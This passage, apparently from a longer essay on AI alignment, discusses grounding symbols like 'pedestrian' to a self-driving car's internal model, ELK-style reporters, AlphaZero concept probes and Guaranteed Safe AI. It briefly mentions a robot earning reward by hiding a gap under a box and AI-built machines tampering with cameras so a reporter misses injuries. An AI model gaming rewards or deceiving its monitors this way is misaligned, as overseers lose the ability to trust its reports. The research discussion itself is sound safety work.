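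The third premise can mean two things. If a map may do anything on images outside the evidence, several maps always fit, and the premise is trivially true. But then the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to every trained classifier and to a child who has learned "dog" from a few dozen dogs, and many classifiers and nearly all children generalise well enough. The premise could instead mean that training could realistically arrive at several maps. In the digit experiments, this was false when one network read each digit separately and was trained on every pair, and true when the sums never mixed even and odd digits. So this version of the premise has to be checked for each graph, network and training set, rather than settled by a general argument.

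As for the fourth, whether two maps disagree too rarely to matter depends on how the map is used. Suppose a map wrongly reports a clear road for one plan in 10,000. An operator who uses it only to describe a car's behaviour will seldom be misled. But if a planner searches a million plans for the fastest one in which `pedestrian` stays off, about 100 of those plans will send the car towards someone the map has missed. Ignoring people saves time, so these plans will tend to rank near the top, and the planner may well choose one. The robot that could earn reward by hiding the gap under a box presented the same danger. Christiano and colleagues have in mind using the map to choose plans, which is why even rare disagreements worry them so much.

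The argument is therefore sound for some systems and not for others. It does show that clear names don't remove the problem, because the choice between maps never depends on the symbols' names.

### Where a fixed vocabulary helps

Building a reporter for the vault is harder than grounding a knowledge graph. The reporter has to answer questions in ordinary language about a predictor that could have almost any internal structure. A grounding map has a fixed list of symbols, and the rules that connect them are available in advance, so researchers can count wrong assignments and occasionally prove that there are none, but they have no comparable check for the vault.

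However, the proofs assume that the intended concepts exist as functions of the input and are enough to explain the correct answers. A probe also needs the network's representation to preserve the distinction it reads. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems, some about levels of detail and others about context, which differ in difficulty and need different methods. The same seems true of grounding maps.

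**The agent lacks the concept.** Suppose *x*₁ shows a person crossing, *x*₂ shows a wheelie bin rolling across the road, and the encoder gives both the same representation, *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). Then *g*(*f*(*x*₁)) = *g*(*f*(*x*₂)) for every grounding map *g*, so every map is wrong about at least one scene. A car that had only ever needed to avoid moving obstacles might well have such an encoder. More labels for the probe won't help, so the operator would have to retrain the encoder. The fault is easy to notice, because no probe will work well on a test set that includes rolling bins.

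**The agent divides the concept more finely than the graph does.** Christiano and colleagues' predictor, which records the contents of every point in space, is an extreme case. In a milder case, the car has ten separate features for adults walking, children running, people in wheelchairs and so on, and `pedestrian` should be on when any of them is active. If the labelled scenes cover only seven of these features, a map can include or leave out each of the other three, so 2³ = 8 maps fit the labels. Listing kinds of pedestrian in the graph would help only if the list matched the car's features. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches where the AI's internal terms are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and might not look like concepts to us at all.

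**The agent has a concept that the graph's builders never had.** The best-studied case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could use probes to detect many human chess concepts in its network. This is encouraging for anyone with a hand-built graph, because the network had learned those concepts without seeing any human games.

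In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that human concepts leave out. They compared positions from lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with positions from lines it rejected, and found directions in the network's activations that separated the two. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's own games captured it better than human games did. After four grandmasters studied sample positions with AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

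An operator could have correctly attached every symbol in a hand-built chess ontology and still have had no symbol for the idea behind a particular move. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn some of these ideas. But the grandmasters received only examples, with no name or definition, so the new node would need an arbitrary label such as G1073. And because the researchers kept only the directions that another network could learn, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on ideas that are harder to teach.

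Missing concepts may matter less than they seem to. In 2021 Christiano considered an AI that builds tiny machines for which people have no concept. If the machines hurt somebody, the injury is still an event in human terms, and a graph with a symbol for injuries could represent it. Christiano tentatively thought that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand. But if the machines interfere with the cameras, a map that predicts what people would conclude from the video will indicate that nobody is hurt, which is the failure described in the vault example.

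### Attempts at proof

Byrnes, who once proposed Cyc as the readable side of an interpretability tool, has also considered whether such a model could support proofs about an AI's goals. One of two strategies he discusses starts with objects in three-dimensional space, defines them exactly, and translates the AI's model into that language. He doubts this would work well for concepts like honesty, a solar cell's efficiency, or even daytime. Wentworth answered that natural abstractions need not have a particular location. For example, light readings taken all over a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the information they share.

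The other strategy starts from a model people can read, such as Cyc, and matches its entries to the AI's. Byrnes expects at best a fuzzy, many-to-many match, with some entries on each side having no counterpart. He finds it hard to see how anyone could prove something rigorous from that. His one source of hope is that programs have learned to translate between languages without paired texts. In January 2026, he listed several related research programmes but said he had yet to find a complete path to alignment that he believed in.

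That verdict is discouraging for proofs, and it comes from someone who would like hand-built world models to exist. It is less damaging to more modest uses, since an engineer could still use a fuzzy match to decide where to look when a car behaves strangely.

Guaranteed safe AI, a programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, avoids reading the agent's own model. It has three parts: an explicit world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which has to prove that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The agent can remain unreadable because the proof concerns its outputs. The proof shows that a plan is safe if the world behaves as the model describes.

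For the junction, that removes the need to find `pedestrian` among the policy network's activations. The system still needs a grounding map, which now connects the sensors to the world model, so a proof can still be valid when the system misses a pedestrian, as it could in the ambulance case.

A cautious world model can reduce this dependence. Engineers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows everything the real system could do, and perhaps more. Suppose the model allows anything taller than half a metre and within two metres of the lane to move into it at up to three metres per second. Such an object could reach the lane in about 0.7 seconds, and a car at ten metres per second would travel nearly seven metres in that time. A verifier could require the car to drive slowly enough to cope, whether the object was a child or a wheelie bin. This rule makes the car slower, but it doesn't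 use `pedestrian`. It needs a detector for tall objects, and a laser scanner can measure height fairly directly.

It is hard to see how this would extend to concepts that no instrument measures. One question raised in the discussion around *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. Even for a car, the model's assumptions can stop being true. The University of York notes that a deployed system has to keep checking them and work out what changes such as lower visibility or a less reliable sensor mean for safety. Engineers can write such checks for fog much more easily than for a kind of road user they have never imagined.

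Other researchers have asked whether any automatic method could be guaranteed to find the right map. In 2022 Alex Flint and colleagues imagined a method that takes a finite set of easy cases with correct labels and produces a reporter for one yes-or-no question. The reporter never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and it outputs "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set. The operator can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. Enough repetitions would turn a small set of easy examples into a reporter that recognises every case in which the answer is "yes". Flint and colleagues thought this was too good to be true and took it as a hint that no such method exists, though they did not find a formal contradiction.

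Their critics thought the hint was weak. One pointed out that requiring the method to keep its guarantee for every enlarged set is a much stronger assumption than it first appears, especially if the later sets include cases where the question has no clear meaning. Another suggested that the process could stop early, once it had covered the cases that follow safely from the examples. A third said that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and that a planner could then keep to plans for which the answer was clearly "yes". These replies seem enough to block an impossibility proof, but they don't provide the method.

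Flint and colleagues answered the suggestion of stopping early with a story in which a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog passes every examination but starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. A diamond mirrored in the same way would lose nothing that people value. Whether mirroring takes a case outside the safe set therefore depends on what people want from the thing, and a set of easy examples may not contain that information. A car can treat every doubtful object as a pedestrian and accept some unnecessary stops, provided that something flags the object as doubtful. In the story, the dog's owner has never heard of mirror-image molecules and would have labelled the dog healthy without hesitation.
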